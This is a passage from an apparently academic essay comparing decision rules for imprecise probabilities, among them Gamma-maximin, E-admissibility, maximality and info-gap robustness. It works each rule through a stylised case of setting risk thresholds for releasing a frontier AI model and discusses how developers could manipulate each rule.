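| Option | Regret at p = 0.001 | Regret at p = 0.05 | Regret at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 41.2 | 91.0 |
| Limited release | 1.8 | 18.4 | 43.1 |
| Safeguarded release | 3.1 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Hold back | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Safeguarded release has the smallest maximum regret on both intervals, 3.1 on the narrower and 4.6 on the wider. Holding back would have the smallest only if the upper end rose above about 0.14. This result seems reasonable for a developer that cares about lost benefits as well as losses, and the decision depends less on whether the upper end is 0.05 or 0.06.

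But the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose the upper end is 0.12 and the developer can only hold back or release with safeguards. The largest regret is 5.9 for holding back and 6.7 for safeguarded release, so the developer holds back. If open release is also available, the largest regret for holding back rises to 9.0, because open release would have been so profitable if p were 0.001. The developer now releases with safeguards, although it would never choose open release.

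Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness, and that robust choice legitimately depends on context. On that view, the change isn't necessarily irrational, but it would still be a serious defect in a threshold. The developer usually draws up the list of options, and could add a reckless one to make a risky one acceptable. Gamma-maximin scores each option independently of the others, so adding a reckless option wouldn't change the risky one's score.

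### When one extreme estimate decides

The main practical objection to Gamma-maximin is that a single distribution can decide the outcome, however weak its support. Suppose nineteen analysts give estimates of p between 0.001 and 0.05, averaging 0.0255, and a twentieth gives 0.10. If the credal set has to include all twenty estimates, the twentieth changes the decision from release to refusal, even though safeguarded release is worth $2.9 billion at their average of about 0.029. Adding more low estimates can't reverse that decision.

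The rule also discourages developers from looking hard for ways their tests could be wrong. Doing so tends to raise the upper end of a developer's range, while a less curious developer reports a narrower range and passes.

A credal set should contain the distributions that the evidence leaves open, not every number that anyone has suggested. Estimates that conflict with the test results or come without reasons should be excluded. But someone has to decide which estimates qualify, and if the developer does this after seeing how each one would affect the result, Gamma-maximin offers little protection. A threshold based on Gamma-maximin therefore needs a standard for admitting estimates at least as much as a number, and an outsider should apply that standard.

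The objection is more damaging when the evidence rules out nothing, so that p could be anything from 0 to 1. Troffaes notes that the rule then reduces to plain maximin, which compares the worst outcomes and ignores probability. In the release example, the worst outcomes are losses of $1,000 billion, $500 billion and $100 billion for the three kinds of release, and no loss for holding back, so the developer would hold back even if a safe model would bring in a trillion dollars.

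Hill discusses a simpler case with two urns. One contains black and white balls in a completely unknown proportion, and the other contains one black ball and 99 white ones. For someone who admits every possible proportion for the unknown urn, the lower probability of drawing black from it is zero. The rule therefore favours betting on black from the other urn, where the chance is one in a hundred, though few people would choose that way.

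Hill replies that a person's set of probabilities is allowed to go beyond the evidence. Someone who gives black a single probability of 0.5 also goes beyond it, and there is no obvious reason to forbid this only to people who use sets. A person whose range for the unknown urn is 0.4 to 0.6 would value the bet as if it had a 40% chance of winning, and would easily prefer it to the bet with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

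This saves the rule for an individual but makes it harder to use in regulation. The narrower range might reflect a belief that extreme urns are unlikely or just more tolerance for uncertainty, and choices alone can't show which. Under Gamma-maximin, if two people value outcomes alike, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when her set of probabilities contains the other's. Hill observes that in public decisions, experts often supply the facts while society or its representatives supply the values, and that this division is compromised if the experts' sets already contain an attitude to uncertainty. A regulator who receives the range 0.001 to 0.05 can't tell whether the developer has good evidence against 0.10 or is just willing to take more risk.

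A regulator could deal with this by requiring the set to reflect only the evidence and stating any relaxation openly in the decision rule, for example as a value of α. Hill himself prefers to let the width of the set depend on the stakes.

The case in which nothing is ruled out is also less common than the objection implies. To release the model with safeguards, the developer only has to show that p is below about 0.057, not that the model is safe. Better safeguards would raise this break-even point by reducing the loss. If they cut the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion and the benefit stayed the same, it would rise to about 0.107 (6 / 56), and the model would pass even on the wider evidence. A developer that can't show that p is below the break-even point has a weak case for release when holding back costs nothing.

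### One decision or a whole policy

A person can follow a worst-case rule at every step and still end up worse off for certain. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes two successive choices under plain maximin, each between a certain gain of 1 and a bet. The first bet pays 3 if it rains tomorrow, and the second pays 3 if it doesn't. Maximin recommends the certain gain both times, for a total of 2, although taking both bets would guarantee 3. Gamma-maximin gives the same advice if the probability of rain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, because each bet's worst expected value is then 0.6, less than the certain 1.

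The two bets hedge each other, just as the bets on black and yellow did. If someone considered both choices together, Gamma-maximin would recommend taking both bets. A regulator that approves models one at a time could miss similar hedges between them, though models trained by similar methods are more likely to fail together than to offset each other. A person who follows the rule may also pay to avoid evidence, even if they plan ahead.

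Pettigrew doesn't regard the rain example as decisive, because a rule that does badly in one sequence of choices might make up for it in others. He proposes asking whether someone who used a rule to choose among decision rules, before knowing which decisions they would face, would choose that same rule. He argues that nearly all the rules for imprecise probabilities fail this test. This gives a regulator reason to doubt these rules but not to reject them, because the test measures only how good the resulting choices are, and a public rule must also be predictable and hard to manipulate.

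In alignment theory, infra-Bayesianism applies a worst-case expectation to whole policies, which specify what an AI agent will do after every history of actions and observations. Ordinary Bayesian agents need a hypothesis that describes their environment completely, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave others open, so each policy leads to a credal set over possible futures instead of a single distribution. The agent chooses the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest, which is Gamma-maximin expressed in losses. Researchers use this to look for guarantees about how an agent would behave and learn, rather than to decide whether a company should release a model.

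Even for a single decision, the rule can select an option that does not have the highest expected value under any probability. In Troffaes' coin example, it selects a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, although at every probability of heads some other bet has a higher expected value. The gap is smallest when the probability of heads is 0.4, where two of the other bets have an expected value of 2.40.

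## E-admissibility: keeping every option that some reasonable probability favours

Isaac Levi's rule would exclude the coin bet that always pays 2.35, because it is never the best option. An option d is E-admissible if the credal set C contains at least one distribution P for which

E_P(d) ≥ E_P(e) for every rival option e

so d has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under P. Levi, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, proposed in 1974 that a rational person should choose only among E-admissible options.

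Peter Walley preferred a more lenient rule, maximality, which rules out an option only if one rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Interval dominance is even more lenient, ruling out an option only if some rival's lower expectation is above the option's upper one, so that their ranges of expected value don't overlap.

The six bets in Troffaes' coin example, where the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, show how the rules differ:

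| Payoff on heads / tails | Range of expected value | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 / 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 / 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2.35 / 2.35 | 2.35 | no | yes | yes |
| 4.10 / −0.30 | 0.93 to 2.78 | no | no | yes |
| 0.50 / 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no | no |

The bet that pays 4 on heads is better than the one that pays 4.10 at every probability in the range, though only by 0.02 when the probability of heads is 0.70. Interval dominance doesn't detect this because it compares the worst case for one bet with the best case for the other, and those occur at different probabilities. Denœux thinks interval dominance leaves too many options for this reason.

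Every E-admissible option is maximal, because an option that is best under some distribution can't be worse than the same rival under all of them. Every maximal option survives interval dominance, because a rival whose lowest expected value exceeds an option's highest is better than that option under every distribution. When there are only two options, E-admissibility and maximality select the same options.

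Sharper evidence can shorten these lists but never lengthen them, because removing a distribution from the credal set doesn't change which options are best under those that remain. Gamma-maximin, by contrast, replaces one choice with another in the release example as the set narrows.

### What survives in the release example

Open release is best when p is below 0.0044, safeguarded release from there to 0.0566, and holding back above that. The rules therefore give these results:

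| Rule | p from 0.001 to 0.05 | p from 0.001 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | open, safeguarded | open, safeguarded, hold back |
| Maximality | open, limited, safeguarded | all four |
| Interval dominance | open, limited, safeguarded | all four |

On the narrower evidence, all three rules exclude holding back, because safeguarded release is worth at least $0.7 billion at every value of p.

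Limited release is never best, because safeguarded release beats it when p is above about 0.0042 and open release beats it when p is below about 0.0046. But neither beats it over the whole interval, so limited release is maximal.

Limited release narrowly misses being E-admissible. At a p of about 0.0044, it is worth $5.45 billion, while open and safeguarded release are each worth $5.53 billion. If limited release of a safe model gained $7.8 billion instead of $7.7 billion, it would be the best option for a small range of p. Nobody could estimate a model's benefits that accurately. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose an intermediate rule that lets the user set how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility. A regulator could use a rule like this to avoid excluding an option over a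 difference smaller than the error in the payoffs.

### Testing for E-admissibility

With only two states, an analyst can find the best option at each p by comparing straight lines. Larger problems need a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, which must satisfy every constraint that defines the credal set, and a shortfall for each rival. The shortfall is the amount by which the option's expected value falls below that rival's, or zero if it doesn't. In the form that Denœux gives, the test for option d is:

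minimise the sum of the shortfalls λ_e, subject to E_P(d) + λ_e ≥ E_P(e) and λ_e ≥ 0 for every rival e, with P in C

An option is E-admissible exactly when its minimum is zero. For limited release, the minimum is about $0.14 billion, at a p of about 0.0046, where limited release ties with open release but does worse than safeguarded release. For holding back, the minimum is $0.7 billion on the narrower evidence and zero on the wider.

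Testing n options takes n of these programmes. Maximality requires n² − n lower expectations, one for each ordered pair of options, while interval dominance requires only 2n lower and upper expectations. For 100 options, that is 9,900 for maximality and 200 for interval dominance. Troffaes suggests applying interval dominance first, since any option it rules out would also fail the stricter tests.

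Constraints on p can also come from choices between options. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, start from options that a decision-maker definitely rejects and work out which probabilities are compatible with those rejections. For example, a panel that can't agree on a range for p might still agree to reject open release whenever safeguarded release is available. That judgement implies that p is above 0.0044, and the panel can use this bound in later decisions.

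### The dispute over the middle option

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues against maximality with a pair of gambles on a hypothesis whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. One gamble pays $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The other pays $55 if it is false and loses $45 if it is true. A person can also decline both and get nothing. At every probability, at least one gamble has an expected value of $5 or more, so declining is never best.

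Now suppose each gamble pays $45 or loses $55. Declining is then best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility allows it, unlike in the first case. Maximality allows declining in both cases, because neither gamble beats it at every probability. Levi objects that maximality considers only which option wins each pairwise comparison, not by how much.

In a later paper, *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) considers two allies who value outcomes alike but disagree about probabilities. George wants to stay the course in the Iraq War, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal in between. Suppose each scores his favourite option 1 and his least favourite 0. If both score the phased withdrawal below one half, no weighted average of their probabilities makes it best, so Levi's rule prohibits the compromise.

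More generally, the middle option is never best if its two scores add up to less than 1. Among the three kinds of release, someone who puts p at 0.001 would give limited release a score of 0.42, and someone who puts p at 0.05 would give it 0.55. The total is 0.97, just under 1, so limited release is never the best of the three.

It may seem strange for a safety rule to exclude limited release, which could lose $500 billion, but keep open release, which could lose $1,000 billion. Comparing limited release with a lottery helps explain why. A developer that chose open release with probability 0.43 and safeguarded release with probability 0.57 would have an expected gain of $7.72 billion if the model was safe and an expected loss of $487 billion if it was dangerous. Both figures are better than those for limited release. Nobody should release a model by lottery, but the comparison shows that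 limited release gives up too much benefit for the protection it adds.

However, maximality has the practical advantage that a regulator who uses it to reject an option can always name a better one. Under E-admissibility, a regulator who rejects limited release can say only that either open or safeguarded release would be better, depending on p.

E-admissibility also depends on the list of options. If the developer leaves out safeguarded release, limited release becomes the best option for p between about 0.0046 and 0.0152, and so becomes E-admissible. Adding an option can't make an existing one E-admissible, because an option that wasn't best under any distribution still won't be best when the list is longer. A developer therefore can't justify a risky release by adding a reckless one to the list, as it could under minimax regret. But it could justify one by claiming that strong safeguards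 are impractical, so the regulator would have to check that claim.

### What each rule gives up

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies exactly which principles separate the two rules. He starts from a person's choices, without assuming that the person has any probabilities. A choice function takes any finite list of options and returns the ones the person doesn't reject. A person rejects an option when convinced that something else on the list is better by at least some small margin, even without knowing which option is better or how small the margin is.

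De Bock derives a set of basic conditions from this interpretation and calls a choice function that meets them Archimedean. One condition is that adding the same payoffs to every option must not change the choice. He then considers two further principles:

- Binariness means that an option survives in a list exactly when it survives against each rival separately.
- Mixingness means, roughly, that if a mixture of several options is better than some alternative, at least one of those options must also be better than it.

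An Archimedean choice function satisfies binariness if and only if it is maximality applied to some set of probabilities, and mixingness if and only if it is E-admissibility applied to some such set. If it satisfies both, the set can contain only one probability distribution, and the rule is expected value maximisation.

Limited release is permissible under binariness because no rival beats it on its own, but impermissible under mixingness because a mixture of open and safeguarded release beats it. A regulator who accepts imprecise probabilities and De Bock's basic conditions has to give up one of the two principles. His theorem doesn't determine which one, and he concedes that his central condition is perhaps the least intuitive part of the framework. The result also covers credal sets that exclude their end points, such as "p is strictly below 0.01", which an earlier version of the theory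 couldn't represent.

Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility also treat mixtures differently. Gamma-maximin ranks a coin toss between the bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn above either bet alone. But under each single distribution, one of the two bets is worth at least as much as the mixture. Hedging therefore adds no value under E-admissibility, and a mixture of options that are never best is never best either. However, E-admissibility does not provide a complete ranking of the options, which Gamma-maximin always does.

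The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld compared E-admissibility with Gamma-maximin and favoured E-admissibility. According to Troffaes, he argued against Gamma-maximin in problems where one decision follows another. The case against Gamma-maximin is weaker for a single release decision, because a regulator may value a definite answer more than consistency about mixtures that no developer would use.

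### Choosing from the list

Levi calls an option obligatory only if it is the sole E-admissible one. If several remain, each is permissible as far as expected value is concerned, and other considerations may decide between them. On the narrower evidence, a regulator can rule out holding back and limited release, but still has to decide whether to require safeguards.

Levi's own theory allows a second step, comparing how badly the options could turn out, which he calls their security. Open release has the largest possible loss and holding back has none, so this step selects safeguarded release on the narrower evidence and holding back on the wider evidence.

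Gamma-maximin makes the same choices here, but the two methods can disagree. The three E-admissible coin bets have worst payoffs of 0, 0 and 2, so Levi's second step selects the bet that pays 3 or 2. The first step has already excluded the bet that always pays 2.35.

The second step also brings back Gamma-maximin's sensitivity to one extreme estimate. If a single analyst puts p at 0.10, holding back joins the list, and the comparison of worst outcomes then selects it.

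A law could instead set a default for cases where several options remain, such as the option with the strictest safeguards. On the narrower evidence, that would again mean safeguarded release. A default that let the developer choose would allow open release on the same evidence, so the default matters as much as the rule that produces the list.

A panel could also vote. Suppose its members agree about the payoffs, and each votes for the option with the higher expected value at their own estimate of p. The ranking of any two options reverses at only one value of p, so the majority in each pairwise vote sides with the member whose estimate is the median, and the panel chooses whichever option is best at that estimate. An extreme member can't decide the outcome, but the vote in effect replaces the credal set with one number.

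One could also choose the option that is best over the largest part of the credal set. Jansen and colleagues propose two measures of this kind. Measured by length, open release is best over 7% of the narrower interval and safeguarded release over the other 93%. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are 38% and 62%. Safeguarded release also has the largest share of the wider interval on either scale. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on spreading weight evenly over the interval, which the evidence doesn't justify.

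### Defending the riskiest option

If the developer makes the final choice, it can always defend open release by pointing to the low end of its range. The option with the highest upper expectation is always E-admissible, because it is best under the distribution that gives it that value. Raising the upper end of the range doesn't change this, so open release would stay on the list even if p could be anything from 0.001 to 1 and its expected loss could be as high as $1,000 billion.

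Under E-admissibility, a single estimate below 0.0044 keeps open release on the list, whereas under Gamma-maximin a single high estimate can block a release. A developer can easily commission low estimates and has little reason to run tests that might rule them out, since vague evidence never removes an option.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it should leave the choice open when the evidence doesn't settle it. When the rule returns several options, Decadt and colleagues take this to mean that it has rejected the others and that the information doesn't warrant a choice among those that remain. Levi holds that choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit a person to calling it the best. On this view, a developer that cites the rule has shown only that the evidence doesn't exclude open release.

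The list also shows which evidence would help narrow the choice. On the narrower interval, a test that raised the lower end above 0.0044 would leave safeguarded release as the only E-admissible option, but one that reduced the upper end from 0.05 to 0.02 would not change the list.

The reply works for E-admissibility as a summary of the evidence, but a developer has to act even when the evidence doesn't settle what to do, and a company would probably read "permissible" in a regulation as authorisation. Anyone writing a threshold that uses the rule would need to describe the options on the list as "not excluded" and state separately how to choose among them. Even philosophers who favour sets of probabilities can be unenthusiastic about the available rules. Bradley defends such sets in a thesis, but reaches largely negative conclusions about the rules it discusses, including Levi's and Walley's,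 and about their possible applications to climate decisions.

The rule also doesn't use information that a regulator has even without knowing p. The regret figures for the narrower evidence show that choosing open over safeguarded release gains at most $3.1 billion in expected value but can lose $41.2 billion. E-admissibility treats the two options alike because each is best for some value of p in the interval.

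## Info-gap robustness and confidence levels: asking how wrong the estimate may be

Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility both require someone to specify where the credal set ends, and in the release example the decision can depend on whether it ends at 0.05 or 0.06. Info-gap theory doesn't require that boundary. The analyst starts with one estimate, which may be badly wrong, and works out how wrong it could be before an option stops giving an acceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method, and ecologists and biosecurity analysts have since adopted it.

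Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the idea with a beam supported at each end. The engineer has an estimate of the load on each metre of the beam but doesn't know how far the real load may differ from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 600 newtons per metre, and the beam fails if the bending moment (the turning force that bends it) exceeds 2,000 newton-metres. The moment is greatest in the middle, where a uniform load of w on a beam of length L produces wL²/8. The estimated load produces 1,200 newton-metres, and the beam reaches its limit at 1,000 newtons per metre. The load could also vary along the beam, but the worst case is when it is too high everywhere. The estimate can therefore be 400 newtons per metre too low before the beam can fail, and this margin is the beam's robustness.

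The method has three parts. The first is a starting estimate, here 600. The second is a family of sets that grow around the estimate as a number h increases. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The third is a required result, here that the beam must not fail. If U(h) is the set of probability distributions within an error of h, and r is the lowest acceptable expected value, then for an option d:

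robustness of d = the largest h for which E_P(d) ≥ r for every P in U(h)

The developer prefers the option with the largest robustness. Nobody has to say how large the error really is.

### The release example with an estimate of 0.002

Suppose the developer's best estimate of p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 0.002, and let p be as high as 0.002(1 + h). An h of 1 means the true figure could be double the estimate. An h of 4 allows p to reach the limit of 0.01, an h of 24 allows 0.05, and an h of 49 allows 0.10. The true figure could also be lower than the estimate, but that would only strengthen the case for release.

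Since the value of each kind of release falls as p rises, its robustness depends on the highest p at which it still meets the requirement. Open release is worth 10 − 1010p, so it is worth at least $1 billion as long as p is no more than 9/1010, or 0.0089. That is 4.5 times the estimate, which gives a robustness of 3.5. The same calculation for the other options, with values in billions of dollars, gives:

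| Option | Value at the estimate | Robustness if at least 1 is required | If at least 5 is required | If at least 5.7 is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Limited release | 6.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Safeguarded release | 5.8 | 22.6 | 3.7 | 0.42 |
| Hold back | 0 | fails | fails | fails |

If society requires an expected gain of $1 billion, safeguarded release is by far the most robust, because it meets the requirement until p reaches 0.047. At a requirement of $5.7 billion, the ranking of the three releases reverses. Open release becomes more robust than safeguarded release once the requirement exceeds about $5.5 billion, which both meet until p reaches 0.0044.

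The table also shows that a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error, which is true of the method in general. A developer that requires the full $8 billion its own estimate predicts for open release has no room for error. Anyone who defends a release by quoting its value at the best estimate therefore runs the risk that even a small error in the estimate could leave the release short of that value.

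In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) regards the reversal as a strength. He describes an "innovation dilemma", in which a new technology looks better than the familiar one but is also much more uncertain. The familiar one is the right choice if it reliably meets the need, but the new one is worth trying if the familiar one clearly doesn't. Aiming for a good enough result, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, is often safer than aiming for the best result that a doubtful model predicts.

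In a safety rule, however, the reversal is alarming. A developer that insists on $5.7 billion would choose open release and call it the robust choice, although on the narrower evidence, where p could be 0.05, open release has an expected loss of $40.5 billion. Robustness depends only on how far p can rise before an option misses the requirement, not on how large the shortfall becomes as p rises further. At a p of 0.05, safeguarded release would miss the requirement by $5 billion, and open release would miss it by $46.2 billion.

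The choice therefore depends mostly on the required result. Holding back is worth zero at every p, so it has unlimited robustness if the requirement is zero or less, and none if it is higher. Safeguarded release is the most robust option for requirements between zero and $5.5 billion, and open release is the most robust for those between $5.5 billion and $8 billion. Above $8 billion, every option fails. A developer that could set its own requirement could make any option the most robust except limited release.

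### Errors in the payoffs

The earlier rules treated the payoffs (the values placed on outcomes) as exact and only the probability p as imprecise. Info-gap analysis can allow for errors in both, as Regan and colleagues (2005) did when they reanalysed an older decision problem about rhino conservation.

Suppose the estimated loss from a dangerous model could be too low by the same factor as the estimate of p. With a requirement of $1 billion, the robustness of safeguarded release then falls from 22.6 to 4.0, that of limited release from 5.6 to 1.6, and that of open release from 3.5 to 1.1. Robustness falls because the two errors multiply. If p and the loss are each five times their estimates, the expected loss is 25 times as large. The $100 billion loss in the example is no better founded than the 0.002 probability, so a developer that tested only p would considerably overstate its margin.

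Ben-Haim also defines a counterpart to robustness called opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. Open release could reach a windfall of $9 billion if p were about half the estimate, while the other options could never reach it. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, and adds that analysts of health and technological safety usually concentrate on robustness. A regulator of frontier AI should probably also concentrate on robustness, since opportuneness favours whichever option has the most to gain.

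### The charge that the analysis is local

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by local robustness*, argues that the theory's measure of robustness is the radius of stability, which engineers have used since the 1960s. This is the size of the largest region around a system's normal operating point within which the system stays stable. It works well for small disturbances around a known point. But info-gap theory applies it to severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little more than a guess and there is no reason to think the truth lies near it.

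In an invented example, a developer expects 20 attacks a month on its model and has to choose between two monitoring systems. The first works at low volumes, because staff can check every alert, and at high volumes, because a surge is obvious, but it fails between 40 and 50 attacks. The second works up to 60 attacks and fails at every higher volume. The first system's robustness is 1, because it first fails at 100% above the estimate, and the second's is 2, because it first fails at 200% above. Info-gap analysis therefore recommends the second system, even if the volume could be anything up to 1,000 and the first would work over nearly all of that range, because the growing set of volumes it considers stops at each system's first failure.

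The ranking can also depend on the starting estimate, in which case it is a guess if the estimate is. Two of Troffaes' coin bets show this, one paying 4 on heads and the other paying 4 on tails. If the required expected value is 1.5, the bet on heads meets it when the probability of heads is at least 0.375, and the bet on tails meets it when that probability is at most 0.625. The bet on tails has more room for error if the estimate is 0.45, but the bet on heads has more if the estimate is 0.55.

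Hayes, Barry and colleagues make a related criticism of info-gap decision theory (IGDT) in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). Someone who finds a large robustness reassuring is assuming that large errors are less plausible than small ones, but IGDT is not supposed to assume this. Hayes and colleagues object that "plausibility is being evoked within IGDT in an ad hoc manner" (quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013). They want anyone who applies the method to explain why it should give useful answers in that particular case, not just assert that it handles severe uncertainty.

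Ben-Haim (2010) denies that info-gap theory is local. He argues that the family of sets usually grows without limit, and that the analysis is meant to find how wrong the estimate can be, without assuming that it is right. Ben-Haim (2012) adds that a small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while a large one justifies it over a wide range.

The ecologist Mark Burgman offered a different defence in 2008. He thought Sniedovich defined severe uncertainty too narrowly to be useful, presumably because an ecologist's estimate is seldom a wild guess. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) records Sniedovich's reply that he had no definition of his own and was using Ben-Haim's, under which the estimate can be a wild guess and is likely to be substantially wrong. Sniedovich seems to be right about that. The method is a sensible way to test how much a decision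 depends on the estimate when the estimate contains real information, but not when it is a guess.

The release example escapes the worst of the criticism, because every kind of release gets steadily worse as p rises. Safeguarded release meets a requirement of $1 billion at every p from zero to 0.047 and at none above that, so there is no later range that the analysis has missed. The ranking doesn't depend on the starting estimate either, as long as every release meets the requirement there. But the size of the robustness does:

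| Starting estimate of p | Robustness of safeguarded release if at least $1 billion is required | Highest p at which it meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.2 | 0.047 |
| 0.002 | 22.6 | 0.047 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.047 |

A developer that reported only its robustness could double that figure by halving its estimate. The last column doesn't depend on the estimate, and it is the part worth reporting.

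After the developer reports this result, somebody must still judge whether the evidence rules out values of p above 0.047. Info-gap theory was supposed to avoid this boundary question. Ben-Haim accepts that deciding "how robust is robust enough" requires a value judgement. For a risk threshold, it also requires a factual judgement about how wrong such estimates tend to be.

### Whether info-gap is maximin under another name

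Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, also insists that info-gap robustness is a form of maximin, the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In the equivalent game, the developer names an option and a value of h, and nature then picks any p in the set of that size. The developer scores h if the option still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. The best score the developer can guarantee is the largest robustness among the options, so maximising robustness is a maximin problem in which the score is h rather than money.

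Ben-Haim replies that the two strategies use different information and can lead to different choices, even when the analyst has the information for both. Finding the worst case in money requires knowing how large the uncertainty is, while maximising robustness requires knowing which result is acceptable. In the release example, with p between 0.001 and 0.05, Gamma-maximin selects safeguarded release, but info-gap analysis with a requirement of $5.7 billion selects open release. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe a robust choice as a maximin choice by supposing a suitable range of uncertainty, but adds that decision-makers can't adjust their own beliefs to fit that description.

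Both men are partly right. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but two maximin problems with different scores can have different solutions. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, worked out how closely the two methods agree, using the example of a herd of 250 imported animals. An inspector has to decide how many to test without knowing the probability that any one animal is infected. Testing costs money, but letting an infected animal through costs far more, 10 million units in their model. If the inspector will accept an expected cost of up to 3 million, the most robust choice is to test ten animals, which keeps the expected cost within that limit for any probability of infection up to about 0.0015. If the limit is 0.5 million, the most robust choice is to test two, which keeps the expected cost within the limit only for probabilities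 up to about 0.0002.

Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap choice for a given budget is the same as the Gamma-maximin choice for a matching range of probabilities. The info-gap choice is then also maximal. In the release example, a requirement of $1 billion matches a range for p with an upper limit of 0.047, and a requirement of $5.7 billion matches one with an upper limit of 0.0043. The method recommended open release because requiring $5.7 billion has the same effect as assuming that p can't exceed 0.0043, an assumption with no support in the evidence.

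The conditions matter in some cases, as two examples from Troffaes and Gosling show. Suppose two precautions both keep the worst-case cost at zero, one for errors of up to 1 and the other for errors of up to 2. For errors of up to 1, Gamma-maximin ranks them equally, while info-gap analysis ranks the second higher. In the other example, the worst-case costs of both options jump past the budget at the same error, so info-gap analysis ranks them equally, although one has a lower worst-case cost throughout. Troffaes and Gosling think a reasonable person would agree with info-gap analysis in the first case and with Gamma-maximin in the second.

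Burgman and Regan defended the theory again in a 2014 letter. Burgman took the connection with maximin as support for info-gap's consistency. Info-gap's defenders also point out that it shows how the ranking of options changes as uncertainty grows, whereas a single worst-case calculation gives the ranking for only one uncertainty set. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, replied that the letter claimed to fill a gap that older methods had filled decades earlier. That objection is about who deserves credit and doesn't show that the curves are useless. Troffaes and Gosling recommend them for exploring which options are maximal and for helping people state their trade-offs.

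Ben-Haim also argues that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is more likely to meet the requirement, which is a stronger argument for info-gap than its novelty. The release example satisfies those conditions. Safeguarded release earns at least $1 billion whenever p is no more than 0.047, and open release does so only when p is no more than 0.0089. Safeguarded release is therefore at least as likely to earn $1 billion, whatever weights anyone puts on the possible values of p. The developer can compare the two options without choosing any weights, which few of the other methods allow. But the comparison only ranks the options, and Ben-Haim acknowledges that the more likely one may still be very unlikely to succeed. The two monitoring systems don't satisfy the conditions, since the less robust one could easily be more likely to work.

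For a risk threshold, info-gap analysis is probably most useful as a test that each option must pass, rather than as a way to choose between options. A regulator could require a release to keep a positive expected value even if the developer's best estimate of p were ten times too low. If the estimate is 0.002, each release is tested at a p of 0.02. At that probability, safeguarded release has an expected value of $3.9 billion, while limited release has an expected loss of $2.5 billion and open release an expected loss of $10.2 billion. This test would define the "safety margin" that the EU Code of Practice leaves undefined. The factor of ten should come from the record of how wrong similar estimates have been. The developer shouldn't be free to choose the estimate, because that choice can change the result. If the estimate were 0.0255, the arithmetic midpoint of the narrower interval, safeguarded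 release would fail the same test too.

### Sets ranked by confidence

In info-gap theory, the sets grow by a formula. A larger h means a larger error, but h does not measure how strong the evidence is against errors of that size. The confidence approach also uses nested sets, but ranks them by how firmly the evidence supports them. This accounts for plausibility explicitly, which answers Hayes and colleagues' complaint about info-gap.

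The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an early version in 1982. They describe a woman who is invited to bet on tennis matches. She knows a lot about the players in one match and judges them evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in another. She might say 0.5 for both, but the first figure is much more reliable. Under their proposal, she starts with every probability distribution that her information doesn't rule out, discards those that aren't reliable enough, and applies Gamma-maximin to the rest. Her attitude to risk determines how reliable a distribution must be to be kept.

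Brian Hill, of the business school HEC Paris, makes the required level of confidence depend on what is at stake. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that a probability judgement should count in an important decision only if the decision-maker holds it with a correspondingly high degree of confidence. Hill (2022) represents those degrees by a "confidence ranking", a nested family of sets in which each set contains the distributions compatible with everything the person believes at that level of confidence or above. The more confidence a decision requires, the fewer beliefs a person can use, and the larger the set becomes. Combined with the worst-case rule, this means choosing the option d with the largest value of

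minimum of E_P(d) over all P in C(s)

where s is the size of the stakes and C(s) is the set for the level of confidence that those stakes require.

In the release example, independent evaluators might be moderately confident that p lies between 0.001 and 0.05, but highly confident only that it lies between 0.001 and 0.10. Both intervals describe the same evidence, and the stakes determine which one to use. Suppose the rules require moderate confidence if an option could lose up to $20 billion and high confidence if it could lose more. A full safeguarded release could lose $100 billion, so the developer must use the wider interval. The worst expected value in that interval is a loss of $4.6 billion, so the developer holds the model back.

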